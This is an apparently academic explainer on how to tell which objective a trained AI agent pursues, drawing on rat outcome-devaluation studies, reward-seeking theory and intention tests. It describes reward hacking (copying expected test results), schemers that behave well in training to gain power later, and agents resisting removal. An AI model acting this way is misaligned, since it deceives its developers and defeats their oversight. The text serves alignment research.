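Theorem 5.1 concerns the agent's policy, which more than one mechanism could produce. Suppose an agent reports its beliefs about most code but has memorised that "correct" is the rewarded answer when two processes collide. On the training cases, it gives the same answers as an agent that models the evaluator in detail. Their answers would differ if the evaluator started making a new kind of mistake, which only the agent with the detailed model could anticipate. So if the evaluator's mistakes are learnable, a capable agent will give some dishonest answers, but it may not think about the evaluator at all.

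### When the evaluator is faultless during training

Theorem 5.2 covers an evaluator that never errs in training but errs elsewhere. In training, the same policies are then optimal for giving true answers and for matching the evaluator, but the two goals require different answers wherever the evaluator errs. This meets the second condition of Lemma 1. So if training may output any agent that is optimal on the training cases, it may output the evaluation simulator.

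Theorem 5.1 shows that a capable agent will inevitably simulate the evaluator, whereas Theorem 5.2 shows only that an agent might. Developers who find and remove every mistaken label move from the situation in Theorem 5.1 to the one in Theorem 5.2. This removes the incentive to simulate the evaluator but doesn't create an incentive against it.

The theorem leaves two ways to avoid its conclusion. The evaluator could be right in every case, or the training method could favour honest agents for some reason other than their behaviour. The paper suggests providing feedback through *interpretability* methods, which examine the computations inside a network.

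### Why adding difficult cases helps with only one of the faults

When a system has learned the wrong lesson, a common remedy is to add training cases in which that lesson fails. Suppose a patch earns a reward of 1 if it passes the test suite and 0 if it fails. The three controllers then earn the following rewards, if none makes a mistake.

| Situation | Intended controller | Proxy-tracking controller | Cached controller |
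|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bug | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Faulty test suite | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Unusual bug | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Weak tests | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Let $f$ be the share of training cases with faulty suites, $u$ the share with unusual bugs, and $w$ the share with weak tests. On average, the intended controller earns $1-f-w$, the cached controller $1-f-u$, and the proxy-tracking controller 1.

With each share at 1%, the intended and cached controllers both average 0.98. If the developers raise the share of unusual bugs to 10%, the cached controller falls to 0.89 and the other averages don't change. This drop gives training a stronger signal to replace the cached controller. If the developers instead raise the share of weak tests to 10%, the intended controller falls to 0.89. In the added cases, tracking the verdict leads to bad patches, and training penalises the controller the developers want.

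The asymmetry arises because the evaluator supplies the reward and the cue does not. In any situation $s$, a proxy-tracking controller that predicts the evaluator correctly chooses an action $a_{\text{proxy}}$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid s, a_{\text{proxy}}] = \max_a \mathbb{E}[R \mid s, a].$$

No controller can score higher in any situation than a proxy-tracking controller that correctly predicts the evaluator's verdict. The intended controller can at best match its score, whatever mix of cases the same evaluator marks. Training does penalise a proxy-tracking controller that mispredicts the verdict, but this pushes it to predict the verdict better.

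Højmark and colleagues make the same point about large language models. They describe adding cases of this sort as the standard remedy for a model that pursues a proxy, but warn that this may fail when the proxy is the grader's judgement. Wherever that judgement differs from what the developers intended, training discourages the intended action.

### Trusted labels and better evaluators

Developers can penalise a controller for tracking a bad verdict only by changing the source of the reward in the disputed cases. Suppose engineers check every patch in the cases with weak tests, and their verdict replaces the test suite's. Repairing the import program now earns 1, and the familiar fix that leaves the courier without a phone number earns 0. A controller that tracks only the test suite does badly, and training weakens it. But a controller that tracks whatever supplies the reward can switch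 to predicting the engineers' verdict and keep its perfect score.

Checking every case by hand is expensive. Suppose the engineers check only a random fraction $q$ of these cases, the system can't tell which, and a patch that they find to be broken earns $-L$. Repairing the import earns $q$ on average, since only the engineers give credit for it. The familiar fix earns $(1-q) - qL$. The repair is therefore the more rewarding choice when

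$$q > \frac{1}{2+L}.$$

The engineers have to check more than half the cases if there is no penalty, but just over 5% is enough if the penalty is 18. These checks lead even a controller that pursues only the verdict to produce a working patch, but they don't change its objective. If the engineers stop checking and the system detects this, this controller will return to the familiar fix.

A better evaluator removes the problem if it is right in every situation the system will face, including after release. The intended and proxy-tracking controllers then make the same choices wherever it matters. This may be realistic for a narrow task that people can check thoroughly, and better instruments can make more tasks checkable. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives the example of Neptune, whose existence astronomers inferred from irregularities in Uranus's orbit before Johann Galle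 observed it through a telescope in 1846. The paper expresses doubt that every fact of interest will become observable in this way. Christiano and colleagues also recommend using many independent sensors, but they consider it dangerous to rely on adding ever more of them to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

Developers can also change their instructions instead of the evaluator. In *inoculation prompting*, they tell the model during training to do whatever the flawed evaluator rewards, so that exploiting a weak test counts as following instructions. After training, they remove the instruction. Højmark and colleagues call this a partial remedy, because the model may still generalise in undesirable ways.

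### Reward-seeking, reward hacking and high reward

Højmark and colleagues count a model as *reward-seeking* to the extent that it represents its grader internally and its beliefs about the grader's preferences guide its choices. They use "grader" broadly, to include a reward model in training, the scorer in a test and a monitor used after release. By this definition, a model can earn a lot of reward without seeking it. Turner's trash-collecting agent, for example, could do so using routines for recognising and moving trash, without representing a grader.

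*Reward hacking* is behaviour that earns a system a high score in a way its designers did not intend, such as copying the expected test results into a program instead of making the program calculate them. This behaviour can have different causes. One agent might copy the results because it has concluded that the grader only compares outputs. Another might do it out of habit, because copying has earned high scores in hundreds of similar tasks.

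Suppose both agents learn that the grader on the next task will also read the code and reject copied results. The first agent stops copying because its choice depended on a belief about the grader, while the second keeps copying, as a cached controller would. Only the first is a reward-seeker, although both have been hacking their reward in the same way.

A reward-seeker also needn't hack anything. If the tests are thorough, the easiest way to pass them may be to write a program that works. Developers therefore can't conclude that a model ignores the grader just because they see no reward hacking, or that it has reward as a goal just because they do.

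### Seeking approval for its own sake or for another purpose

A *terminal* reward-seeker wants the evaluator's approval for its own sake, while an *instrumental* one wants it as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals or gaining influence later. Both are proxy-tracking controllers as long as they choose the actions they expect the evaluator to approve.

Shah and colleagues describe an extreme instrumental case. They compare an intended model, which does what its designers want, with a deceptive model, which has some undesired goal but behaves well in training to avoid being penalised for acting against their wishes. The deceptive model's goal might have nothing to do with its tasks or its grader. Since the two models behave identically in training, either could emerge even if the designers reward only what they intend.

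The difference between terminal and instrumental reward-seeking matters when graders lose their power over the model. An instrumental reward-seeker then has no reason to keep pleasing them. It is less clear what a terminal reward-seeker would do without a grader, because nothing defines the approval it wants. It might behave as if it were still in training. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes this as quite plausible and suggests that developers might keep training such a model during deployment to keep its behaviour reasonable.

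Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) sorts advanced models into four classes along similar lines. Two of them try to get reward, which Carlsmith calls playing the training game:

- A *reward-on-the-episode seeker* wants reward for its own sake. An episode is roughly the set of actions that share one reward, such as all the steps in fixing a bug.
- A *schemer* seeks reward in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for itself or for other AI systems.
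- A *training saint* directly pursues the goal that the training process rewards.
- A *misgeneralised non-training-gamer* pursues some other goal that happened to go along with reward in training, without aiming at reward.

A training saint has the intended controller only if the developers specified the goal they wanted. Carlsmith worries most about schemers, partly because they have more reason to hide. A reward-on-the-episode seeker will reveal itself if someone credibly offers it reward for bad behaviour, whereas a schemer may turn down the offer to protect its longer-term plans.

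### Why several motives can do equally well in training

Mallen and Shlegeris's behavioural selection model puts these possibilities on one causal graph, in which each node is a possible result of the system's actions and arrows run from causes to effects. For the coding agent, we can simplify the graph to a chain. The agent submits a patch, the patch passes the tests, and the evaluator gives a reward. Training then strengthens the pattern of computation that chose the patch, and this pattern influences the system's behaviour after release, which may have further results, such as the power to pursue a long-term goal.

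A pattern's *fitness* is how effectively its actions lead to its having influence after release. Redwood Research identifies three families of motives that can be close to maximally fit:

- *Fitness-seekers* want influence after release for its own sake, or want something just before it in the chain, such as reward.
- *Schemers* want something that comes after it, such as long-term power, and seek influence as a means.
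- *Kludges* are collections of motives and habits from earlier in the chain, such as pleasing the user or copying the expected test results, which together produce highly rewarded behaviour.

The fitness-seeker, the schemer and the kludge all submit the patch that passes. The fitness-seeker does so for the reward or the influence it brings. The schemer does so because reward helps it survive training, which it must do to reach its long-term goal. The kludge may have no plan for getting reward, but training has shaped its motives and habits to produce the patch that earns it.

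The intended controller aims at a different node, a program that works for the user. A working program usually passes the tests, so this controller is about as fit as the others if the evaluator is reliable. It loses fitness whenever a broken patch passes or a working one fails. Inoculation prompting can also help by bringing the rewarded behaviour closer to what a well-intentioned model would do under its instructions.

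If several motives are equally fit, something other than fitness must determine which one emerges. A Redwood Research essay suggests one consideration that favours fitness-seekers over schemers. A schemer needs an extra step of reasoning to conclude that it should seek fitness only while this serves its long-term goal. If that step never changes the schemer's actions in training, it might atrophy and leave a plain fitness-seeker. The essay offers this as a possibility, not an experimental result.

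Even within the family of fitness-seekers, training may be unable to distinguish one motive from another. Some might want the reward for the whole episode, while others want the *return* on their current action, which is the sum of later rewards with more distant ones discounted:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

Developers commonly give a language model a single reward at the end of an episode. Without discounting, the return on every action then equals that reward, so the two motives favour the same behaviour. A third kind of fitness-seeker wants to be the system that developers deploy. It would give up reward to avoid being removed, so it could be harder to detect than a system that takes any reward on offer.

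### Does training on reward create a desire for reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner objects to the inference from "training selects for reward" to "the trained agent wants reward". He defines a *reward optimizer* as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. He accepts that such agents are possible but doubts that reinforcement learning will usually produce them.

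Turner's first argument is about which thoughts reward strengthens. When a person enjoys a pizza with friends, the reward may strengthen thoughts like "the pizza shop is nearby". It strengthens the thought "this will be rewarding" only if the person had that thought and it contributed to the decision. Similarly, the trash-collecting robot may work out that its reward comes from a button a human presses. But training has strengthened its trash-collecting routines, so Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button.

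Turner's second argument is that selecting for reward also selects for everything that goes along with it. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then agents that want reward, the goal or red objects all do equally well. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that mainly aim at it. He also rejects an appeal to theorems that guarantee convergence on the policy with the most reward, because they assume much more thorough exploration than a real agent could survive.

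In the comments on the essay, Paul Christiano replied that a policy of choosing actions expected to lead to reward tends to outperform a policy of trying to complete the task, so he usually expects training to select the reward-seeking policy over time. He thought limited exploration wouldn't prevent this unless reward and task completion matched perfectly in practice. Lukas Finnveden gave the example of a model that learns from human ratings, which can almost always do slightly better by working out which action people will rate most highly, even if the ratings are mostly sensible.

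Steve Byrnes, another commenter, defended a weaker version of Turner's claim, that the agent won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward. Early in training, when completing tasks closely matches reward, an agent might come to value completing them. If it then became clever enough to understand its situation, it might avoid experiences that would change its values. Byrnes also pointed out that training methods have other built-in biases, such as *regularisation*, which typically favours simpler solutions, and that these can outweigh a small difference in reward.

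In the patch example, the proxy-tracking controller's advantage over the intended one is $f+w$, the share of training cases in which the test suite is faulty or weak. If that share is zero, Turner's argument about red objects applies, and selection for reward gives no advantage to pursuing reward. If the share is larger and the errors are predictable, Christiano and Finnveden are right that something else will earn more reward than pursuing the task, but it might be a collection of learned exceptions rather than a general policy of predicting the grader.

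Training on many tasks may favour the general policy. Turner himself notes that many tasks could strengthen reward-focused thinking, while each task-specific routine gets practice only on its own task. Unlike his robot, language models are also trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not analysed this case. He has since accepted that such models may already have thoughts about reward that training could strengthen, but he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't by itself turn them into reward optimizers.

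He could be right about that even if reward-seeking, as Højmark and colleagues define it, is common, which their measurements on one OpenAI training run suggest it may be. A coding agent can let its guesses about the grader influence its patches without always preferring a high score to a working program when the two conflict. Christiano agrees that the policies reinforcement learning produces are probably not purely optimising anything, and Turner agrees that reward can become an agent's goal. On either view, knowing which actions earned reward doesn't establish why the agent took them.

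## Pursuing an outcome and repeating a stored response

Unlike the intended and proxy-tracking controllers, the cached controller doesn't predict what its action will do. Psychologists studying rats have made a similar distinction since at least the early 1980s. Their main method is to make the outcome less valuable to the animal and see whether the animal stops working for it.

### Making the food worthless

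An animal's action is *goal-directed* if the animal performs it because it expects a certain outcome and currently wants that outcome. A *habit* is a response that a cue triggers whether or not the animal still wants the outcome. A hungry rat that presses a lever and gets food could be acting in either way. *Outcome devaluation* distinguishes the two by making the food worthless to the rat after it has learned to press.

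Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and also gave them a second food that didn't depend on pressing. They then gave some rats an aversion to the food they had worked for, and others an aversion to the free food, by letting them eat it and injecting them with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. In an *extinction test*, where the rats had the lever but pressing it produced no food, rats averse to the food they had worked for pressed less than rats averse to the free food.

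Both groups had been ill and both had come to dislike a food, so general sickness can't explain the difference. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. No rat had pressed the lever and received a food it had already learned to dislike. To press less, a rat had to combine its knowledge that the lever produced a certain food with its separately learned dislike of that food.

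Adams (1982), in *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation*, found that longer training can remove the effect of devaluation. Rats that had earned 100 rewards pressed the lever less after the food was devalued. Rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as rats whose food had not been devalued, apparently because their pressing had changed from a goal-directed action into a habit.

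In a 1985 paper, Dickinson argued that the amount of training matters less than what the animal experiences during it. A well-practised rat presses at a steady rate and food arrives at a steady rate, so it no longer sees its rewards rise and fall with its pressing. Short training on a schedule that links pressing only loosely to food also favours habits, and long training doesn't always produce habits. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* reports that rats that had just drunk alcohol pressed less for alcohol than rats that had just drunk sucrose, even after at least 100 training sessions. A developer therefore can't infer from the length of a training run that an AI system has a cached controller.

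### Cached values and planning

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, explained the two kinds of behaviour by two ways of computing what an action is worth. One is to store a running estimate of the reward that has followed the action. If $Q$ is the estimate and $r$ the latest reward, a simple update is

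$$Q \leftarrow Q + 0.1\,(r - Q)$$

Starting from 0, $n$ rewards of 1 bring the estimate to $1 - 0.9^n$. After 50 rewards it is about 0.995.

Now suppose the food becomes worthless while the rat is away from the lever. The rat has not pressed, so nothing has updated $Q$, and at the first test the lever still has a value of 0.995. The number contains no record that the reward was food. A planner computes the value afresh from what it believes the action will produce and what that outcome is now worth:

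$$\sum_{o} P(o \mid \text{press})\,v(o) = 1 \times 0 = 0$$

The planner has no reason to press even once. A controller that acts on the stored number is a cached controller.

Reinforcement learning researchers call the two approaches *model-free* and *model-based*. A model here predicts which situation follows each action and what reward each situation brings. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, describe the choice between them as a trade-off between flexibility and speed. If one route in a maze becomes blocked, a model-based system changes one entry in its model and recomputes. A model-free system has to relearn every cached value that depended on that route, but it only has to look up a number when it chooses an action.

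Daw and his co-authors proposed that the brain computes both estimates and relies on the more certain one. Early in training, planning makes better use of limited experience. With practice, cached values become more reliable, while planning's long chain of predictions still introduces errors. Control therefore passes from planning to the cache, as in Adams's experiment.

### Why the test withholds the food

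If the test delivered the devalued food, a rat pressing out of habit, with only a cached value to guide it, would soon stop, just as a planner would. Suppose the pellets now make the rat feel sick, a reward of −1, and every press delivers a pellet. The cached value would fall from 0.995 to below zero after seven presses.

The test provides no food, so the reward is 0 for every rat. After seven presses, the cached value is about 0.48 whether or not the rat has an aversion to the food, so any difference between the two groups must come from something other than the cached value.

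Experiments show the same contrast. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats with an aversion to sucrose pellets pressed a lever as much as other rats when it delivered no pellets, but pressed less once it delivered them again. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1* describes a similar drop as consistent with direct punishment of the habit.

A rat that keeps pressing when tested without food might still not have a habit, because the aversion to the food may never have taken hold. In the amphetamine experiment, though, the rats that pressed as usual visited the food tray less than rats whose food had not been devalued. This is evidence that the devaluation had worked, even though it hadn't changed their pressing.

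Alternatively, the rat may want the outcome but not know that it has lost its value. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained thirsty rats to get sugar water by performing two actions in sequence, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. They injected half the rats with lithium chloride immediately after a single session with sugar water and the other half six hours later, too late to create an aversion. In the extinction test, the immediate injection reduced the second action but had no effect on the first.

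The first action was not simply a habit. In another experiment, all the rats had the immediate injection, and those that tasted the sugar water again before the test performed the first action less often. Balleine and colleagues conclude that a rat must experience its new dislike before that dislike can influence an action some distance from the reward. They attribute the second action's immediate change to a separate process, in which expecting the reward directly stimulates nearby behaviour.

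So a tester needs evidence that the devaluation worked, that the subject knows about it, and that the subject knows which action produces the outcome. Without that evidence, a planner that lacks this knowledge and a cached controller can give the same result.

### Stored predictions

The division into planners and caches leaves out systems that store something more useful than a single value. The *successor representation* stores how often the agent expects to visit each later state if it continues with its usual policy. Write $M(s,\tilde s)$ for the expected number of visits to state $\tilde s$ after starting in $s$, with later visits counting for less. The value of $s$ is then

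$$V(s) = \sum_{\tilde s} M(s,\tilde s)\,R(\tilde s)$$

where $R(\tilde s)$ is the current reward for being in $\tilde s$. The agent doesn't need to simulate a route. It looks up the stored visits and multiplies them by the rewards.

Suppose a left door leads through a red room to pellets worth 1, and a right door leads through a blue room to sugar water worth 0.6. The agent has stored "left door: one visit to the pellets" and "right door: one visit to the sugar water" (ignoring discounting). If the pellets become worthless, the left door's value immediately drops to 0 and the agent goes right, so it passes the devaluation test without planning.

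The rewards can also stay the same while the rooms that lead to them are swapped. An experimenter puts the agent directly into each room, where it learns that red now leads to sugar water and blue to pellets. Because it hasn't used either door since the change, its stored predictions are still 1 for the left door and 0.6 for the right, so it goes left to the sugar water. A planner connects the doors to the new contents of the rooms and goes right to the pellets.

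This is why Carvalho and colleagues describe the successor representation as well suited to tasks that share their transitions but differ in their rewards. Similarly, a coding agent might stop submitting a certain kind of patch once passing the tests lost its value, but keep submitting it after someone rewrote the tests so that such patches failed. Passing a devaluation test shows that a system's choice depends on information about the outcome, but not that the system worked out the consequences when it chose.

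### Habits that look like planning

The *two-step task*, which researchers often use to study planning in people, has a related weakness. The participant first chooses A or B. For example, A might lead to state X 80% of the time and to state Y otherwise, while B does the reverse. Each state gives a reward with a probability that changes slowly over the experiment.

The informative trials are those with an unusual transition. Suppose the participant values X and Y at 0.5 each, chooses A, lands in Y and gets a reward of 1. The update above raises the value of Y to 0.55. A planner now compares

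- choice A: $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.55 = 0.51$
- choice B: $0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.55 = 0.54$

and switches to B, the usual route to Y. A simple model-free learner repeats A, because a reward followed it.

Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, showed that a more elaborate habit can also make the switch. The learner only has to treat what happened on the last trial as a cue:

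| Last trial ended in | Stored response |
|---|---|
| X with a reward | A |
| X without a reward | B |
| Y with a reward | B |
| Y without a reward | A |

These responses tend to earn rewards because a state that has just given a reward is likely to be rewarding for a while, so ordinary trial and error can strengthen them. The learner then switches to B after the unusual transition without representing that B usually leads to Y.

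Suddenly swapping the transition probabilities can distinguish a planner from a table of stored responses. A planner that knows about the swap changes its choice immediately, while the table keeps giving the old responses. But if swaps are frequent in training and a signal announces each one, the learner can store eight responses instead of four, with four for each version of the task. The test again depends on whether the change is new to the system, just as an unusual bug is a conflict case only while the familiar fix for it is wrong.

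Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, trained an artificial agent with two neural networks on a version of the two-step task with announced swaps. One network proposes a policy and is penalised for complexity. The other can override that policy but is penalised for doing so. With some settings, the overriding network showed the planner's pattern of choices and the simpler network showed the model-free pattern. Other settings produced a mixture, which is also common in people. Because training included the swaps, the planner's pattern does not establish that the network simulated the transitions.

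### Habits without values

Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, report that de Wit and colleagues tried five times to create habits in healthy people by training them far longer than they needed to learn the task, and failed each time. These results weaken the assumption that enough repetition will turn any action into a habit that devaluation tests can detect. They don't show that people have no habits, because laboratory training may be too brief, or participants may pay more attention when they know they are in an experiment.

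Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without values*, question another part of the picture. In the account by Daw and his co-authors, a habit depends on a cached value, which only reward can raise. Miller and his co-authors propose that habits strengthen through repetition alone. If $H$ is the strength of a response to a cue, each repetition changes it by

$$H \leftarrow H + 0.1\,(1 - H)$$

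As before, fifty repetitions take $H$ from 0 to about 0.995, but this time the response would reach that strength without any reward. Reward matters indirectly, because a goal-directed system repeats actions that lead to good outcomes, and that repetition strengthens the habit.

Devaluation can't distinguish these two kinds of habit, because the stored number doesn't change in either while the subject is away from the cue. They differ when training repeats an action without rewarding it. If repetition alone can form a habit, an AI system's cached response need not come from reinforcement learning. A language model trained on thousands of programs that contain the same check might reproduce it even if the check never earned a reward.

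An agent can also combine habit with planning. Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents*, built a language-model agent that has both a memory of cues and habitual actions and a planner that predicts consequences. Borrowing from Miller and his co-authors, they score each action by a weighted sum of its planned value and habit strength, and the agent takes the highest-scoring action.

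Suppose the agent gives planned value a weight of 0.7 and habit a weight of 0.3. A habit of strength 0.9 whose outcome is now worthless scores $0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.27$. An alternative with a planned value of 0.5 and no habit behind it scores $0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.35$, so the agent chooses the alternative. Stress shifts weight from planning to habit. If it halves the planning weight to 0.35 and raises the habit weight to 0.65, the habit scores 0.585 and the alternative 0.175. The agent therefore passes a devaluation test when calm and fails it under stress, so a single test may not show which process controls its behaviour elsewhere.

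### Planning without a built-in planner

Model-free training doesn't have to produce a model-free agent. "Model-free" describes how the training algorithm adjusts the network, not what the trained network computes. If working out the consequences of actions earns more reward, an algorithm that has no model of the environment may still train the network to do it.

The best-studied example is Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level impossible. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained recurrent networks on Sokoban with a model-free algorithm and no built-in planning procedure. The trained agents solved more levels when they had extra time to compute before moving. Extra time should help a controller that is still working on a plan, but not one that only looks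 up a stored response.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) could read from a network's internal activity where the agent would later move and in which direction it would push each box. This internal plan became more accurate when the network had more time to compute. The researchers could also make the agent follow a different route by editing the activity to represent that route, so the agent's choices depended on the plan.

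This is much stronger evidence of planning than high scores alone would be, although it comes from one game, and other networks may solve other tasks differently. It also doesn't show whether an agent is planning to get the boxes onto the targets or to collect the reward that follows, because on ordinary levels the two plans would be the same. Evidence of planning therefore counts against a cached controller but doesn't favour the intended controller over the proxy-tracking one.

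### Guaranteeing the outcome

Another way to remove an agent's reason to act is to give it the outcome for free. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, turn this into a definition of intention. Suppose an agent follows policy $\pi$ and causes an outcome. It intended the outcome if some other available policy $\hat\pi$ would have been at least as good for it with that outcome guaranteed. In the simplest case, with utility $U$ and outcome $O$, the condition is

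$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\bigl[U_{O = O_\pi}\bigr]$$

The subscript on the right means that $O$ takes the value it would have had under $\pi$, whatever the agent does.

In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He wouldn't start the fire if the insurer were going to pay him anyway, so he intended to get the money. He would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy it. The definition also covers people with several reasons, such as a donor who wants to help, to impress friends and to get a tax deduction. Guaranteeing one of these benefits may not be enough to stop the donation, so the full definition uses the smallest set of outcomes that would stop it if they were all guaranteed.

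Nobody can directly observe what an AI system values, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version, in which a tester guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system changes its policy. They prove that the two versions agree if the system makes the best possible choice after every such intervention and departs from its alternative policy only when doing so is strictly better.

The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin still continued to the end of the level when researchers put the coin directly in front of it, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many places collected the coin and stopped heading for the end, so by this test it did intend to get the coin.

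Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. A user who might be having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this change as evidence that GPT-4 intended to get the user medical attention.

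The example has a weakness that the rat experiments avoid. Adams and Dickinson left the lever as it was and changed the food in a separate setting. The sentence about the ambulance changes the model's input, so a stored response to that kind of sentence could produce the same switch. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that even under the behavioural definition, any system that adapts when its environment changes can count as having intentions.

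Another of their examples shows how this can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make C-4. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that the name made the model give more weight to avoiding harm. A stored refusal triggered by the word "C-4" would also explain the change.

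### Devaluation for language-model agents

Schulz and Scheuber propose an experiment closer to the one with rats, to find out whether an AI agent can help explain compulsive behaviour. In an earlier experiment by Gillan and colleagues, patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder kept responding for outcomes they had been told were worthless. They also knew less about which response earned which outcome. Either excessive habit or this poorer knowledge could explain why they kept responding.

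Schulz and Scheuber have not run their version, which has four steps:

1. Train one copy of an agent briefly and an identical copy for much longer, with rewards for responding to cues.
2. Devalue an outcome, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase without announcing it or by telling the agent that the outcome is worthless.
3. Test both copies without feedback, so that the test teaches them nothing.
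4. Ask which response earns which outcome, and then disable the pathway inside the network that links cues directly to responses.

If the agent has a strong habit, only the longer-trained copy should continue responding. That copy should still accurately represent what its responses produce, and disabling the pathway should make it stop. If the agent has a weak grasp of outcomes, both copies should continue responding, both should represent what their responses produce poorly, and disabling the pathway should make no difference.

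The last step, disabling a pathway, matters because language models learn from text about habits. A model might keep responding after long training because that text describes people who do. Schulz and Scheuber therefore suggest a control in which an untrained copy is given a description of the training history. If this copy behaves like the trained one, the behavioural result can't show that training created a habit. Disabling a pathway doesn't change the text the model has processed, so a difference in text can't explain the result. However, this step is only possible if researchers can find separate pathways for habits and goals, and a language model may not have them.

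### Which outcome to devalue

When a rat stops pressing a lever after its food reward is devalued, the experimenters know that it was pressing for the food. A coding agent's patch has at least two outcomes that its developers care about separately, which are that the program works for the user and that it passes the test suite. If the agent changed its behaviour when both outcomes were devalued at once, the developers would know that it had been pursuing an outcome, but not which one.

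Suppose the agent can submit a patch or move on to another task. The tester could make the working program worthless by having the shop retire its invoice program while still counting the tests towards the agent's score. The tester could make the verdict worthless by discarding the score while the shop keeps using the program. In both cases, the tester has to tell the agent about the change and give it no feedback during the test. If only one thing drives each controller, they should behave as follows.

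| What becomes worthless | Intended controller | Proxy-tracking controller | Cached controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working program | moves on | submits | submits |
| Verdict | submits | moves on | submits |
| Both | moves on | moves on | submits |

The first two tests are enough to separate these three controllers even on an ordinary bug, whereas a test that sets the evaluator against the user needs a case where the two conflict.

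The third test is necessary because an agent may have mixed motives. Suppose an agent values a working program at 2, a pass at 2, and the effort of submitting a patch at −1. In each of the first two tests, only one outcome becomes worthless, so submitting still brings a net gain of 1. The agent submits both times and looks like a cached controller. In the third test, both outcomes are worthless and submitting brings a net loss of 1, so the agent does not submit.

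The tester also has to define the outcome that the designers want. If they want the agent to do what its user asks, an intended controller may still submit a patch for a retired program because the user requested one. An agent that pursues only working programs will also try to pass the tests if the shop installs only patches that pass. Ward and colleagues' definition counts the necessary steps towards a goal as intended, so this agent intends both to pass the tests and to produce a working program. The tester can distinguish it from an agent that pursues a pass for its own sake by retiring the program while the score still counts, because only the second agent still has a reason to submit a patch.

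## Whether there is a fact about which objective a system has

Suppose a coding agent has only ever worked on ordinary bugs, and nobody has run a devaluation test or any other test on it. We can't tell from its record which of the three controllers it has. There may still be a right answer, or there may be none, because nothing about the agent makes one objective rather than another the true one.

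### The argument from matching choices

The argument that choices don't reveal an objective has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Two controllers make the same choices in every observed case.
2. Having an objective involves more than making those choices.
3. So the observed choices do not establish which objective the system has.

Premise 1 is true of ordinary bugs by construction, so the argument depends mainly on premise 2. Someone who thinks that having an objective is only a matter of making those choices will conclude that two agents with the same record have the same objective, and that there is nothing more to find out. The argument also assumes that the extra ingredient can differ between the two controllers. If every system that made these choices had the same extra ingredient, the choices would still be a reliable sign of the objective.

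So what more does having an objective involve? There are at least four answers.

### Interpretation and disposition

The *interpretive* answer comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Taking the *intentional stance* towards a system means predicting its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) summarises the view as, roughly, that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent, and that we can only say how well that description models it.

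Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the idea into a calculation. A *device* description maps inputs directly to outputs, as in "turn when there is a wall in front". An *agent* description names a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best action for reaching it. If both kinds of description start out equally probable, then

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{actions}) = \frac{M_g}{M_d + M_g}$$

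where $M_g$ is the average probability that the agent descriptions give to the system's actions, and $M_d$ is the same for the device descriptions.

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent descriptions made its moves about 940 times as probable as the device descriptions did. When it ran in circles, the device descriptions made its moves hundreds of millions of times as probable as the agent descriptions did. In another run the triangle changed course for the green balloon, but the calculation identified the new goal with certainty only after the triangle had entered a particular corridor, because its moves until then were consistent with more than one balloon being the goal.

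Describing the coding agent as a cached controller treats it as a device, while describing it as an intended or proxy-tracking controller treats it as an agent, with a different goal in each case. All three descriptions predict the same patches on ordinary bugs. If a description only has to fit the record, all three are equally correct and premise 2 is false. But the point of the intentional stance is to predict what a system will do, and the three descriptions give different predictions for a faulty test suite. An interpreter who cares about those predictions already thinks that an objective involves more than the recorded choices.

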